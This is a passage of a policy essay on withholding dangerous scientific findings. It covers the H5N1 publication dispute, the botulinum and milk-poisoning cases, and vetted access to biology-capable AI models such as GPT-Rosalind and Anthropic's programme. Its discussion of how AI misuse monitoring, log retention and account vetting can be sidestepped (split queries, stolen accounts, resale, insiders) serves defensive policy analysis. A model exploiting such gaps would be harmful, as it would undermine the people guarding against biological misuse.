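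The six dissenters had read the same manuscripts and heard the same briefing, and they concluded that Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, said he had seen no new data that made the virus look less dangerous. The new facts explain the unanimous vote on Kawaoka's paper fairly well, since his team had worked with a less harmful virus, but they explain much less of the vote on Fouchier's.

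The board's view of the benefits also changed. The majority had seen unpublished evidence about how the virus was evolving in the field, and thought the detailed results could help officials recognise dangerous strains and decide which vaccines to stockpile. The minority replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, and that focusing on the laboratory results could then distract officials from the changes that mattered. Existing surveillance was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. The members therefore disagreed about whether health officials could use the details, as well as whether they were entitled to them.

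The third reason was practical. Collins told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective sharing quickly. Members also heard that redaction could damage an international agreement on sharing flu samples. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks supplied samples to foreign laboratories, and might see redaction as the United States keeping the results to itself. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes Kenneth Berns, a board member, as saying that the board "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international channel and no agency was willing to run one. The board later wrote that it had "found legal and logistical barriers to redaction" and ultimately recommended publishing the revised papers unredacted (NSABB 2016).

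By the time of the vote, members could choose only between publishing a paper in full and not publishing it at all, so the 12 to 6 result doesn't show how many thought full publication was best. If four of the 12 would have chosen redaction, ten of the 18 members would have preferred something other than full publication. Keim and several other members said afterwards that controlled access would have been their first choice, but Keim did not reveal his vote and some of the others may have voted against publication.

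So the case is weak evidence that a redacted paper loses its value, but much better evidence that redaction fails when the people who need the missing details have no way to get them. Both the majority and the minority of the board called for a way to give those people the details, in the same document in which the board recommended publication.

### The quarrel over the process

Osterholm voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's. On 12 April he wrote to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, and somebody leaked the letter. He charged that the agenda "was designed to produce the outcome that occurred", although he said he was not suggesting a sinister motive. As CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) reports, he complained that the flu experts who had advised the board did similar research themselves and had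 an interest in the result. Nobody from frontline flu surveillance had spoken, and he called the security briefing one of the most useless he had ever heard. (Osterholm directs the university centre that publishes CIDRAP News.)

He also thought the board had only postponed the problem. Officials had ruled out redaction because it was difficult, but it would be no easier for the next paper, which might be more dangerous. He predicted that the next such paper would be the breaking point (Maher, *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*).

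Patterson rejected the charges point by point, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She had sent members a draft agenda eight days before the meeting and found no comments from Osterholm. She wrote that officials from the US agriculture department and the WHO had represented surveillance work, and that many members had told her the briefing was thorough. Osterholm said he had suggested independent experts whom the NIH did not invite, but Patterson said the NIH had received no suggestions from him.

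Outsiders cannot easily judge a classified briefing, but Osterholm's complaint about conflicts of interest does not depend on whether anyone planned the outcome. The NIH funded both projects, ran the board that reviewed them, and funded some of the board's members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board who supported publishing both papers, admitted that the risk of offending his funder had crossed his mind, though he said he followed his conscience. An AI company that reviews its own model's answers is in a similar position, because it pays for the review and gains from a decision to release.

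Keim defended the first decision even though the board had abandoned it. He told the Senate committee that the members had found an unusually large risk, and that their recommendation had started an international debate needed for policy. In his view, the split vote in March showed that the board still saw great potential for misuse. He also somewhat regretted the board's quick approval in 2005 of the papers on the 1918 flu virus, which had raised many of the same issues.

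His defence is stronger than the reversal makes it look. In November the board did not know how dangerous the viruses were, and redacting too much was easier to correct than publishing too much, because the journals could add details later but could not withdraw details they had already printed. Caution meant that most health officials had to wait a little over five months for the first paper. The board had asked for redaction, but the journals ended up delaying the papers instead. The delay improved the papers, because during that time the authors corrected a misunderstanding about their results and explained the benefits better.

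### The milk paper

A smaller dispute seven years earlier had involved only delay. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University had written a paper on how vulnerable the US milk supply was to deliberate poisoning, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish it in late May 2005. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the health department, asked the journal not to publish it. He called the paper a "road map for terrorists", according to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*.

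The request came late. Wein had met officials from the health department, the White House and the Department of Homeland Security the previous autumn to discuss the work. He then sent the paper to a health official who had asked for it, heard nothing more, and assumed that nobody objected.

The journal held the paper for about a month while the Academy's leaders met government officials. *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reports that the journal then published it with no substantive changes. Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, wrote that a terrorist would find nothing important in the paper that was not already on the internet, and that publication would help the public and state governments press for better protection. The health department still disagreed. Its spokesman said that if Alberts was wrong, the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with the consequences.

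In meetings during the delay, the Academy learned from the government that the dairy industry had improved its processing since the attacks of September 2001, so the country might be safer than the paper estimated. The authors had lacked this evidence. Wein himself thought the journal had been right to wait and listen, and the pause of a few weeks did little harm.

Alberts later became editor of *Science*, where he handled Fouchier's paper. He had refused to remove anything from the milk paper in 2005, but in 2011 he was willing to remove a great deal from Fouchier's if the right scientists could still get the missing material. The two positions are consistent with what he believed about each paper. He thought an attacker would learn nothing new from the milk paper and that its value lay in alerting the public, which a version shared only among specialists could not have done.

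### The botulinum sequence

In 2013, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the report of a new botulinum toxin without the genetic sequence, which *Science* and *Nature* had not managed to do with earlier hazardous findings. Stephen Arnon and his team at the California Department of Public Health had found the toxin in a sample from a sick baby, and believed that no available antitoxin worked against it.

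Casadevall, Enquist, Keim, Osterholm, Relman and colleagues (2013) praised the decision in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*. They thought the journal had warned the world about a new toxin without giving a skilled person the means to make it, and that secrecy would be needed only until an antitoxin existed. But they listed questions the journal had not answered, such as who counted as a responsible scientist, how other laboratories would confirm the work, and when the secrecy would end.

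NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) found that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked Arnon for the bacterial strain in 2011 but did not receive it until January 2014. At a meeting in May 2012, officials from several agencies asked for it so they could test existing treatments. That September, an NIH official wrote that he was close to giving up on addressing a possible gap in the country's defences. The government had not asked for the sequence to stay secret. The California department had told reporters otherwise, and later apologised for the error.

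Scientists outside government were no better off. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Hannover, said that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories elsewhere to diagnose patients. Eric Johnson, who had studied the toxin for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to the journal that without the materials and data, nobody could judge whether the toxin was new. The editors replied that they had expected the authors to share both with reputable scientists. But they had secured no agreement to do this, and once the paper was in print they had little means of insisting on it.

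NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported that when other scientists finally tested the strain, the antitoxin in the government's emergency stockpile worked against it, and the CDC saw no new threat. Susan Maslanka, who led the later study, suspected the California team had tested an older, weaker antitoxin, though she called this a guess. Once federal scientists knew the standard treatment worked, they considered the sequence less risky and released it.

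Secrecy kept other laboratories from checking the claim that was used to justify it. The CDC needed less than a year with the strain to reach its conclusion. If it had received the strain when it first asked, it could probably have settled the question well before the papers appeared in October 2013, and the journal might have had no reason to redact anything.

Much of the delay came from withholding the live strain rather than from redaction. Arnon could have shared the strain with government laboratories and still kept the sequence out of print. Keim drew roughly this distinction in a 2015 commentary that CIDRAP News' *Novel botulinum toxin less dangerous than thought* summarises. He thought the researchers had behaved responsibly in spotting the danger and the journal's solution was effective, but other laboratories should have received the strain sooner and the sequence in confidence.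 He also suggested such secrecy should have an expiry date.

Before publication, a reviewer for the journal had agreed that releasing the sequence at once was too risky, but thought a paper without it had little value for medicine or defence. The reviewer proposed the simpler course of waiting a year or two and then publishing everything. Fouchier made the same argument to Scientific American. Waiting for a countermeasure would have kept the paper complete, but it would also have postponed the warning. As it turned out, the warning alarmed people about a toxin that doctors could already treat.

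### Partial answers from an AI system

When a journal removes a method from a paper, the paper stays as it is, so the editor has to make the decision correctly only once. An AI system that gives a partial answer is still available for the next question, and it may contain or be able to derive the detail it left out. The developer has to keep that detail from every user who asks for it, in whatever form. If the system correctly withholds the detail 99 times in 100 and 1,000 people ask for it, about ten will get it, and any of them can pass it on.

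The Scientist AI is designed to give identical answers to identical questions, so its developers could at least check that it withheld a detail consistently. But it keeps no memory between questions, so it could not detect by itself that several partial answers to one user added up to the full one. A separate system would have to detect that by keeping records of what people ask.

AI also makes redacting ordinary papers less effective. The WHO participants doubted that removing details would stop knowledgeable scientists from working them out. In 2012 this problem was limited because few hostile readers had the necessary knowledge. An editor who removes details from a paper now has to consider how easily an AI system could supply them, and that may change within months of publication.

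A partial answer keeps its value only if the useful part can be separated from the dangerous part. For the bird flu papers it largely could not, since the majority of the board wanted health officials to watch for the same details it had first wanted to remove. The same was true of the botulinum sequence, which laboratories needed to diagnose patients. In both cases the general conclusion was useful mainly as a warning.

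Many answers from an AI system are easier to divide into safe and hazardous parts. A doctor treating a poisoned patient needs to know the symptoms, tests and treatment, but not how to make the poison. A city official preparing for an outbreak needs to know how many hospital beds to plan for. General answers should serve these people almost as well as complete ones. They are least useful to researchers, who often need the omitted details and whose work Bengio and colleagues most want to accelerate.

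An AI system can also fit its omissions to each question, which an editor cannot do. A redacted paper is the same for every reader, so the editor has to remove whatever might help the most dangerous one. An AI system can explain treatment fully to one person and laboratory safety to another without putting both into the same document. Anthropic's arrangement for Claude Fable 5 was cruder. It passed blocked biology questions to a weaker model, which reduced the quality of the whole answer instead of removing a particular part.

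Trimming answers is a particular problem for a system like the Scientist AI. Its designers want it to give explanations with its probabilities, partly so that people can check its reasoning. If it reports that a new compound is 80 percent likely to be safe but withholds the evidence because it is hazardous, the user can't check the figure, and when the finding is new, nobody else can supply the missing evidence. The scientists who objected to the botulinum paper had the same problem with a human author.

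The system should also tell users that it has left something out. A doctor who mistakes a partial answer for a complete one may overlook a treatment. But disclosing the omission reveals that the missing part is considered dangerous, which is an attention hazard. For most medical questions, the risk to the patient is surely more serious. A brief notice can say that the answer is incomplete without explaining what is missing or why.

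### Delay in cryptography

NSABB's report allowed for scientists to hold back a finding until countermeasures exist and are widely available. This suits some subjects better than others. A vaccine can take years to develop and may fail, but in cryptography, defenders can often replace a weak method with a stronger one that already exists.

If a company's unreleased AI system found a new attack on a widely used kind of encryption, the company could ask outside cryptographers how dangerous the attack is before publishing anything.

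Their answer would depend largely on how fast the attack runs. Suppose its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential. One such formula is n raised to the power log₂ n. For a problem of size 1,024, it gives 2^100 steps, compared with 2^1,024 for the exponential formula 2^n. Even 2^100 steps would be far too many for any computer. Such an attack could matter greatly to theorists without breaking anything in use, so the company would have little reason to hold it back.

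This kind of review would let people who understand the subject judge the danger before everyone else had to react to it, which is close to what the botulinum case lacked. It would be easier to arrange before the company released the system, while nobody outside could ask it the same question.

Other results remain secret. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency described unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. The discoveries led US officials to urge organisations to switch to newer methods faster, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

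The officials were publishing the conclusion without the method, as NSABB had first recommended for the bird flu papers. This approach is more likely to work here because the advice doesn't depend on the missing details. A bank can replace its encryption without knowing exactly what is wrong with it, but a laboratory watching for a dangerous flu strain has to know what to look for.

Hostile governments and criminals would still learn from the warning that there was something to find, and independent cryptographers could not check whether the urgency was justified. Changing encryption during the delay would not protect messages that someone had already intercepted and stored. Many organisations also replace their systems slowly. The details might stay secret for years if the company waited for all of them, but publishing sooner would leave the slowest exposed.

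## Restricted access: full answers for vetted people

Restricted access gives vetted people the full finding and withholds it from everyone else, whereas redaction removes part of it for every reader and delay makes every reader wait. NSABB wanted restricted access for the bird flu papers in 2011 but gave up the idea because nobody could run such a scheme. If somebody can run one now, developers could keep a dangerous answer from most people and still give it in full to the scientists who need it.

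### Why nobody could share the bird flu details

American policy had no middle category between open and secret. Under National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in 1985, the results of federally funded basic research were to stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government was to classify any work that national security required it to control. Classification suited the bird flu papers badly because only people with a security clearance could have read them, which would have shut out nearly every health official in the countries where the virus was spreading. In addition, the US government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, and Fouchier's laboratory was in Rotterdam.

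Keeping the details secret without classifying them raised other problems. If a US agency had held the missing details and passed them to approved scientists, the details would have become agency records, which anyone can request under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts classified documents and trade secrets, among other things, but it has no general exemption for dangerous unclassified science. A ministry in another country that received the details could have faced similar requests under that country's law.

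Export rules were a less obvious obstacle. The United States exempts basic research from most export controls if the researchers intend to publish it openly. Researchers who accept a limit on publication can lose that exemption, and may then need a licence to send their methods to a colleague abroad. Agreeing to redact a paper could therefore make it harder to share the redacted part with the foreign scientists who needed it.

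Somebody would also have had to decide who qualified. NSABB could only advise, and the journals had no staff to vet virologists they didn't know. A US agency might have managed it, but the viruses came from other countries, some of which already distrusted how richer countries used their samples. Indonesia had stopped sending H5N1 samples abroad in 2007, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines Indonesia could not afford.

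Several of these difficulties arise because a government holds the secret. The US records law does not cover private bodies, and an international private body can choose readers without seeming to act for a single country. Microsoft's researchers used roughly this approach thirteen years later.

### A custodian for one paper

In October 2025 *Science* published a study by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz (Microsoft's chief scientific officer) and colleagues on AI protein design and the screening of DNA orders. The researchers judged some of their data and software too sensitive to print, so they deposited them with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva.

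Researchers who want the material apply to IBBIS, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement, which includes a promise of confidentiality, before they receive anything. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by potential harm, from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the scheme going. The rules let IBBIS release material openly once the risk has fallen, and provide for another organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

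The IBBIS scheme settles the questions the botulinum paper left open. A committee decides who counts as a responsible scientist, approved scientists can check the results, and the secrecy can end even if the authors don't volunteer the data. The journal endorsed this arrangement before it printed the paper, whereas the editors who published the botulinum paper relied on the authors to share their data.

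But this was an easier case than bird flu. The people who most needed the withheld material were a small group of specialists who screen DNA orders or build the software for it, and some of them had worked on the study. A paper on a dangerous flu strain would bring requests from hospital laboratories and health ministries in dozens of countries, and a small committee would struggle to assess them before an outbreak spread. If a recipient breaks the agreement, IBBIS can refuse further requests or go to court, but it can't take back the files it has sent. Microsoft announced the scheme as it opened, so its account covers the rules but not how well they have worked.

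### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI has restricted access to a whole model, GPT-Rosalind, which is a version of its general model with extra training for biology and drug discovery. GPT-Rosalind can run scientific software as well as answer questions, so it is not answer-only AI, but deciding who may have its answers poses the same problem. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI launched it in April 2026 for approved business customers in the United States. By June OpenAI was accepting eligible organisations from other countries, and in September it took the model out of preview.

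OpenAI approves organisations first, and each organisation then chooses its users. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, an applicant must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, run secure systems, and give access only to people with a defined need. It must also have a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person responsible for safety. Whoever submits the form must pass a government identity check. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds that the company verifies businesses, screens them for compliance, and has a separate route for selected government bodies working on subjects such as biodefence and public health.

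OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two tiers of access that existed by late 2026. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing papers, analysing data and planning experiments. Research is for frontier work and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Organisations approved for Discovery need a further review to move up to Research. Discovery has its own safeguards and stricter monitoring than Research, so the organisations OpenAI has examined more thoroughly get both the stronger model and the lighter supervision. That makes sense if the review is good, but an organisation wrongly approved for Research could do more harm than one wrongly approved for Discovery.

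OpenAI also has a scheme for organisations that need only its ordinary models with fewer obstacles. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove who they are and describe a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. They may then use the models only for the activities in their application.

OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and relies on vetting users as the main safeguard. It still trained the model to refuse requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. But it does not use the automatic monitors that block suspect answers from its flagship models as they are produced. Approved scientists should therefore have far fewer legitimate questions refused.

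GPT-Rosalind-5.5 seems to differ from the general model GPT-5.5 more in which questions it will answer than in what it knows, so a hostile user would want an approved account mainly to get answers that the general model refuses to give. On a test of predicting how changes to real laboratory procedures affect the results, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8 percent. OpenAI had given GPT-Rosalind-5.5 no special training in virology, and expected it to do worse on virology troubleshooting than GPT-5.5 Pro, which spends about ten times as much computation on each answer.

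After approval, OpenAI looks for signs of weapons work, intruders, and use that does not match the customer's stated purpose. It uses automatic classifiers, patterns across an account or organisation, information from the customer and, where available, specialist reviewers. If it finds a problem, it can ask for an explanation, add monitoring, or narrow or end access.

Neither the system card nor the help page sets an expiry date for approvals. Access continues until OpenAI revokes it or the customer removes a user who no longer needs it. US rules for handling the most dangerous microbes and toxins are stricter. The FBI has to clear each person, and a clearance lasts at most three years. An expiry date forces someone to look again at a laboratory whose staff, funding or aims may have changed. OpenAI says it tries to watch for such changes, and the terms of its scheme for ordinary models require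 customers to report them, but a customer with something to hide has no reason to comply.

OpenAI names Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher among the organisations it works with. Its announcement, application forms and June system card do not give the number of applications or refusals or the usual review time, and they contain no outside audit of its choices.

### Anthropic's verification programme

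Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with most biology blocked, then loosened the block for easier questions. By August 2026, working biologists were the main group who still couldn't get its best answers. That month Anthropic said it was setting up a programme with the US government to let life scientists use its Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants. It did not say how many it had enrolled, what the criteria were, or how long access would last. In the meantime, Fable would keep blocking professional biology and drug development, and scientists in those fields would have to use the less capable Opus models.

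The resulting Life Sciences Verification Program has two levels of authorisation, standard and high-risk. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that only vetted organisations can use that model, because its skill in biology and cybersecurity could be used for good or harm. Mythos lacks some of the safeguards that Fable has, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* explained when the previous generation came out. As with Rosalind, an approved scientist gets fuller answers largely because the company has removed obstacles.

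By default, Anthropic keeps what users send to Mythos for 30 days to check for misuse. That is long enough to investigate an alarm, but if someone spread a project over a year, Anthropic would have only the latest month on file unless it had already noticed something and kept more.

Unlike IBBIS, Anthropic involves the US government. Officials may know things about an applicant that a company can't find out, such as whether an institute has links to a weapons programme. But a foreign laboratory may be unwilling to describe its unpublished work to an American company if American officials might see it. Similar distrust made selective sharing awkward in 2012.

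### What a journal cannot do

A journal's publisher may know who subscribes, but it can't stop subscribers from passing on copies. It also has no useful record of who read a paper or why, and it can't recall what it has printed. An answering system that requires an account can help with all three problems.

The hardest part of recognising danger is working out what someone wants an answer for, which the text of a question rarely revealed in Anthropic's five cases. Vetting helps because customers declare a purpose in advance, and a reviewer can compare their questions with it. Suppose a company is approved to develop treatments for heart disease, and one of its users spends a week asking about the spread of respiratory viruses. Each question might be harmless by itself, and a virologist might ask the same ones every day, but the reviewer would have reason to ask this customer for an explanation.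 The comparison fails if the declared purpose is broad enough to cover almost anything. A laboratory approved for "infectious disease research" could ask about respiratory viruses for years without appearing to depart from its purpose.

Records can help the company detect questions that are harmless individually but dangerous in combination. With a log that covers a whole organisation, it could even find that five colleagues had each asked for one part of something dangerous, although it would have to search for such patterns without assuming that everyone who works together is conspiring.

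Withdrawing access is the least complete of these powers because the user keeps the answers already given. It comes too late if the project depends on a single fact the user has already received. But the evidence on tacit knowledge suggests that most projects would need months of advice on failed experiments, so losing access halfway through would be a serious setback. By contrast, an IBBIS applicant who receives a data file gets everything in that tier at once, so restricted access to a system can be safer than restricted access to a document.

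Restricted access would also suit the Scientist AI better than trimming does, because a vetted scientist could see the whole explanation behind a probability. The system would no longer give everyone the same answer to the same question. But a separate program could check the reader's approval before releasing the answer, so the predictor would need no information about who was asking.

These restrictions don't control what an honest scientist does with an answer. Scientists want to publish, and they would submit a hazardous finding made with GPT-Rosalind to a journal as they would any other. The editor would then have to print it, refuse it or find a custodian such as IBBIS. Vetting readers delays that decision and leaves it to people who understand the subject, but most valuable findings will eventually leave the restricted channel.

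### Insiders and stolen accounts

Vetting excludes most of the people counted in the earlier formula for expected harm, but not necessarily the most dangerous ones. In the invented figures used there, 100 hostile novices and two hostile experts together added 0.04 expected disasters, half from each group. If vetting excludes all the novices and one of the experts, the risk falls to 0.01. But approved users get fuller answers. If these double what the remaining expert gains, the risk is 0.02, so vetting has cut it by half rather than three-quarters. That is still a large improvement, but almost all the remaining risk comes from one person whom the reviewers thought trustworthy.

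In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked for years at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academies committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, the sender was an experienced scientist with a legitimate job at a respectable employer and official permission to handle anthrax.

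To address this risk, OpenAI asks customers with trusted access to its ordinary models to confirm that they review who has access, separate sensitive duties, check backgrounds where appropriate and name someone to watch for insider threats. A large drug company probably does most of this already, but in a six-person university laboratory, the person watching for insider threats may also be the one with the most access.

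A hostile institution is harder to catch than a hostile employee. The conditions test whether an organisation is orderly and secure, and a state weapons programme may be both. Biopreparat, for example, hid Soviet weapons work behind a civilian front. An institute's ability to keep outsiders away from the model is no evidence of how the institute itself intends to use it. Restricting access by country partly addresses this problem, but it also shuts out every honest scientist in the excluded countries.

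Someone who steals or borrows an approved account doesn't have to deceive the reviewers. Suppose a company approves 500 organisations with 40 users each, and thieves take over one account in 1,000 every year. That makes 20 stolen accounts a year. Most of the thieves would probably have no interest in biology, but a thief who did would have a model without real-time blocking. OpenAI's terms for its ordinary models require customers to report a suspected intruder within 24 hours. That is prompt by commercial standards, but Anthropic's orthopoxvirus applicant needed only about an hour to draft a complete research proposal with Opus 5.

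Resale has already caused problems for Anthropic. The service in its chikungunya case gave scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. OpenAI forbids approved customers to share credentials or to build GPT-Rosalind into a product or agent that outsiders can use. It also requires separate approval for API access, which would make resale easiest. These rules limit the ways outsiders can get access, but someone still has to detect customers who break them.

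The most useful further protection might be for the company to require a second approved scientist to confirm any unusually sensitive request. Some high-security laboratories similarly require two people to be present when anyone handles the most dangerous material. A second confirmation would stop a thief with one password or a lone insider. Honest researchers would lose a few minutes now and then, provided the company kept the list of such requests short.

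### Who is left out

The fourth premise requires answers to keep their value, but under restricted access they keep it only for the people who get in. For everyone else, the effect is the same as a refusal. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work. The programme is for select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company.

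Small institutions are at a disadvantage even if nobody means to exclude them, because much of the cost of qualifying is fixed. A small laboratory may be no less trustworthy than a large company but less able to afford to prove it. If security, paperwork and oversight cost $50,000 a year, a company with 1,000 scientists pays $50 for each, while a laboratory with five pays $10,000 for each.

OpenAI has made some effort to correct this. In October 2026 it published *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, which offers eligible laboratories sponsored access. The head of the laboratory can apply, so the university does not need its own agreement. But this access is limited to universities in the United States and excludes use through the programming interface. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers programming-interface access free for defensive projects such as tracking outbreaks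 and developing countermeasures. OpenAI also describes access for the US government and allied partners with approved public health and biodefence missions.

A public health laboratory in a poor country that isn't closely allied with the United States fits none of these offers well. It could apply as an ordinary organisation and pay, if it can meet the security conditions. But such laboratories are often the first to see a new outbreak, and in 2012 the health officials who most needed the bird flu details worked in countries where the virus was already circulating. A scheme that admitted a drug company in Boston within weeks but never admitted a hospital laboratory in Jakarta would protect the details quite well, but it would lose much of their value to public health.

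Money alone does not solve this. In August Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, and credits of up to $50,000 for individual projects. An academic biologist in any eligible country could save a lot of money, but would still get only the Opus models for biology. For a small laboratory, applying for a grant is a harder way to get permission than to cover the price.

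Shared vetting might help more. A regional health body or an organisation like IBBIS could check laboratories once for several AI companies and help smaller laboratories meet the conditions. The companies could also learn from a body that knows local institutions. But one bad approval would give a laboratory access to several systems at once.

### Privacy and the power to refuse

Vetting and monitoring require scientists to disclose a lot to a company. Their applications reveal who works on what, and their questions reveal hypotheses, failed experiments and plans that rivals would like to see. Hospitals and drug companies are also legally required to protect patients' data. OpenAI does not train its models on business customers' data by default, but approval for GPT-Rosalind does not automatically include the option of having OpenAI keep no records.

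To reduce the conflict, Anthropic began introducing a system in autumn 2026 that monitors for danger automatically and lets customers keep the stored data on cloud servers they control. Until it is ready, some customers may use the Fable models for internal business with no data retention. This is a sensible compromise for a hospital, but it gives less reassurance about a customer under suspicion, because investigators might have to ask that customer for the evidence.

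The companies also have conflicts of interest. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has its own laboratory and wants to find treatments for rare diseases. It may therefore be judging applications from competitors and storing their questions. There is no evidence that it has refused a rival or misused a rival's information, and it has a strong commercial reason not to, since customers would leave. But a small company that Anthropic turned down would struggle to tell whether the reason was safety or business. OpenAI has a simpler conflict, because it earns money from the organisations it approves and so has a reason to approve a large customer whose controls are slightly weak.

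Journals are also private and can turn scientists away, but a rejected author can try hundreds of others, while only a few companies offer the most capable models. OpenAI's terms for trusted access to its ordinary models let the company suspend a customer "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. On its help page for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI tells rejected applicants to follow the instructions in their decision notice and does not mention an independent appeal. Forrester complained more broadly that Anthropic defines acceptable risk for research teams around the world without any real public governance.

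The argument for letting companies decide is that they know their models, can act within hours and bear some of the blame if something goes wrong. Governments are slower, and many would use the power to favour their own scientists. But companies could still decide under outside oversight, with a government or an independent body setting the criteria and hearing appeals while the companies handle applications from day to day.

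Outside review of the models is further along than outside review of who gets full answers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun to give a team from METR access similar to its employees', and that it also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. METR will publish its findings. The evaluators' stated task is to assess the risks of the company's models, but people with that much access could also examine a sample of applications. They could check whether two similar laboratories in different countries got the same decision, how long each waited, and whether anyone reconsidered a refusal. To test whether the vetting stops the wrong people, they could submit invented applications and count how many the company approves.

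## Review before the answer exists

Redaction, delay and vetting all apply to an answer that somebody already has. By the time NSABB saw the bird flu manuscripts in 2011, the US government had paid for the experiments and the viruses existed. In *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Butler and Ledford quote Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, on why the board had so little choice: "Information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified." He thought much of the content was already public and the rest would probably leak online.

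Officials concluded that review at the publication stage came too late. A funder who spots the danger in a proposal can still change the experiment or refuse to pay for it, and then no editor has to recognise a dangerous finding or work out how to trim it. With early review, the argument would depend much less on the third and fourth premises. But reviewers would have to judge a result nobody has seen.

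### Reviewing the proposal

On 29 March 2012, the day before NSABB recommended publishing the bird flu papers, the government released a policy that for the first time required every federal research agency to check proposals for dual-use risk. A project needed review if it used one of 15 listed microbes and toxins in one of seven listed kinds of experiment. The agency funding the project reviewed it and could ask for changes to the experiments, tighter security, or a plan for how to communicate the results and to whom. If serious risks remained, the agency could request voluntary redaction, classify the research or withdraw the funding.

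Agencies had 90 days to report the risky projects they were already funding. Anthony Fauci, who directed the infectious disease institute at the NIH, said the NIH had finished its own check and found fewer than ten projects that needed further management. Ebright, who had argued that the government should never have funded the bird flu work, called the policy "a tremendous step forward". But he also saw a serious weakness in having agencies report the outcomes to their own parent departments, with nobody independent checking them.

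A second policy in 2014 made universities and other research institutions responsible for part of the review. Scientists had to identify projects that might be dual-use research of concern, their institution had to assess the risk and write a plan to reduce it, and the funding agency had to approve the plan. The policy still required review only for research covered by the same two lists, and it did not apply to companies that took no federal money.

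In the autumn of 2014 the government went further and paused funding for gain-of-function research that was likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. That summer a federal laboratory had mistakenly sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, and researchers had found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room. The NIH identified 21 projects that included experiments covered by the pause. A pause is hard to weaken because it doesn't depend on a reviewer's judgement of each project, but it stops useful experiments along with reckless ones.

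NSABB used the time to study the question and reported in 2016 that only a small part of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. It recommended that a panel from several disciplines review that part before anyone funded it. The board also wanted an advisory body that would work in public, and asked the government to consider ways to oversee such research regardless of who paid for it. The framework that followed adopted the review before funding much more fully than the other two ideas.

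### Three proposals

The 2017 framework, usually called P3CO (Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight), applied to research that the US health department might fund, and only if the research involved enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These are microbes that somebody has made more transmissible or more harmful, and that would probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill.

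An agency considering a proposal first had to decide whether the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such a microbe. If so, the agency referred it to a group of department officials, who applied eight criteria. They asked, for example, whether a safer method could answer the same question, whether the laboratory could cope with an accident, and whether the scientists would communicate their results responsibly. The group made a recommendation, which the agency could reject. The review did not cover naturally occurring microbes, however dangerous, or disease surveillance, vaccine production and research the department did not fund.

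The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) that the group had reviewed three proposals by September 2022. All three concerned influenza and came from Fauci's institute. Two were projects from 2013 that the pause had interrupted, and the group let them continue in 2018.

The third proposal is the best evidence that early review can work. The group judged it acceptable with extra precautions, but the NIH funded it only after a revision replaced the risky experiments with methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen. An editor could not have achieved this, because the virus would already have existed by the time there was a paper to review.

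The group completed only three reviews in nearly five years, whereas the pause had covered 21 projects. The comparison is loose, since the pause covered a broader class of experiments, and scientists may have proposed little of the most dangerous work. But the group could review only what the agencies referred, and nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people could take the phrase to mean more likely than not and others could take it to mean certain. An experiment with a 30 percent chance of producing a pandemic virus would go unreviewed under either reading. NIH officials considered the criteria clear, although their own infectious disease institute had written extra guidance in which it told staff to refer doubtful cases.

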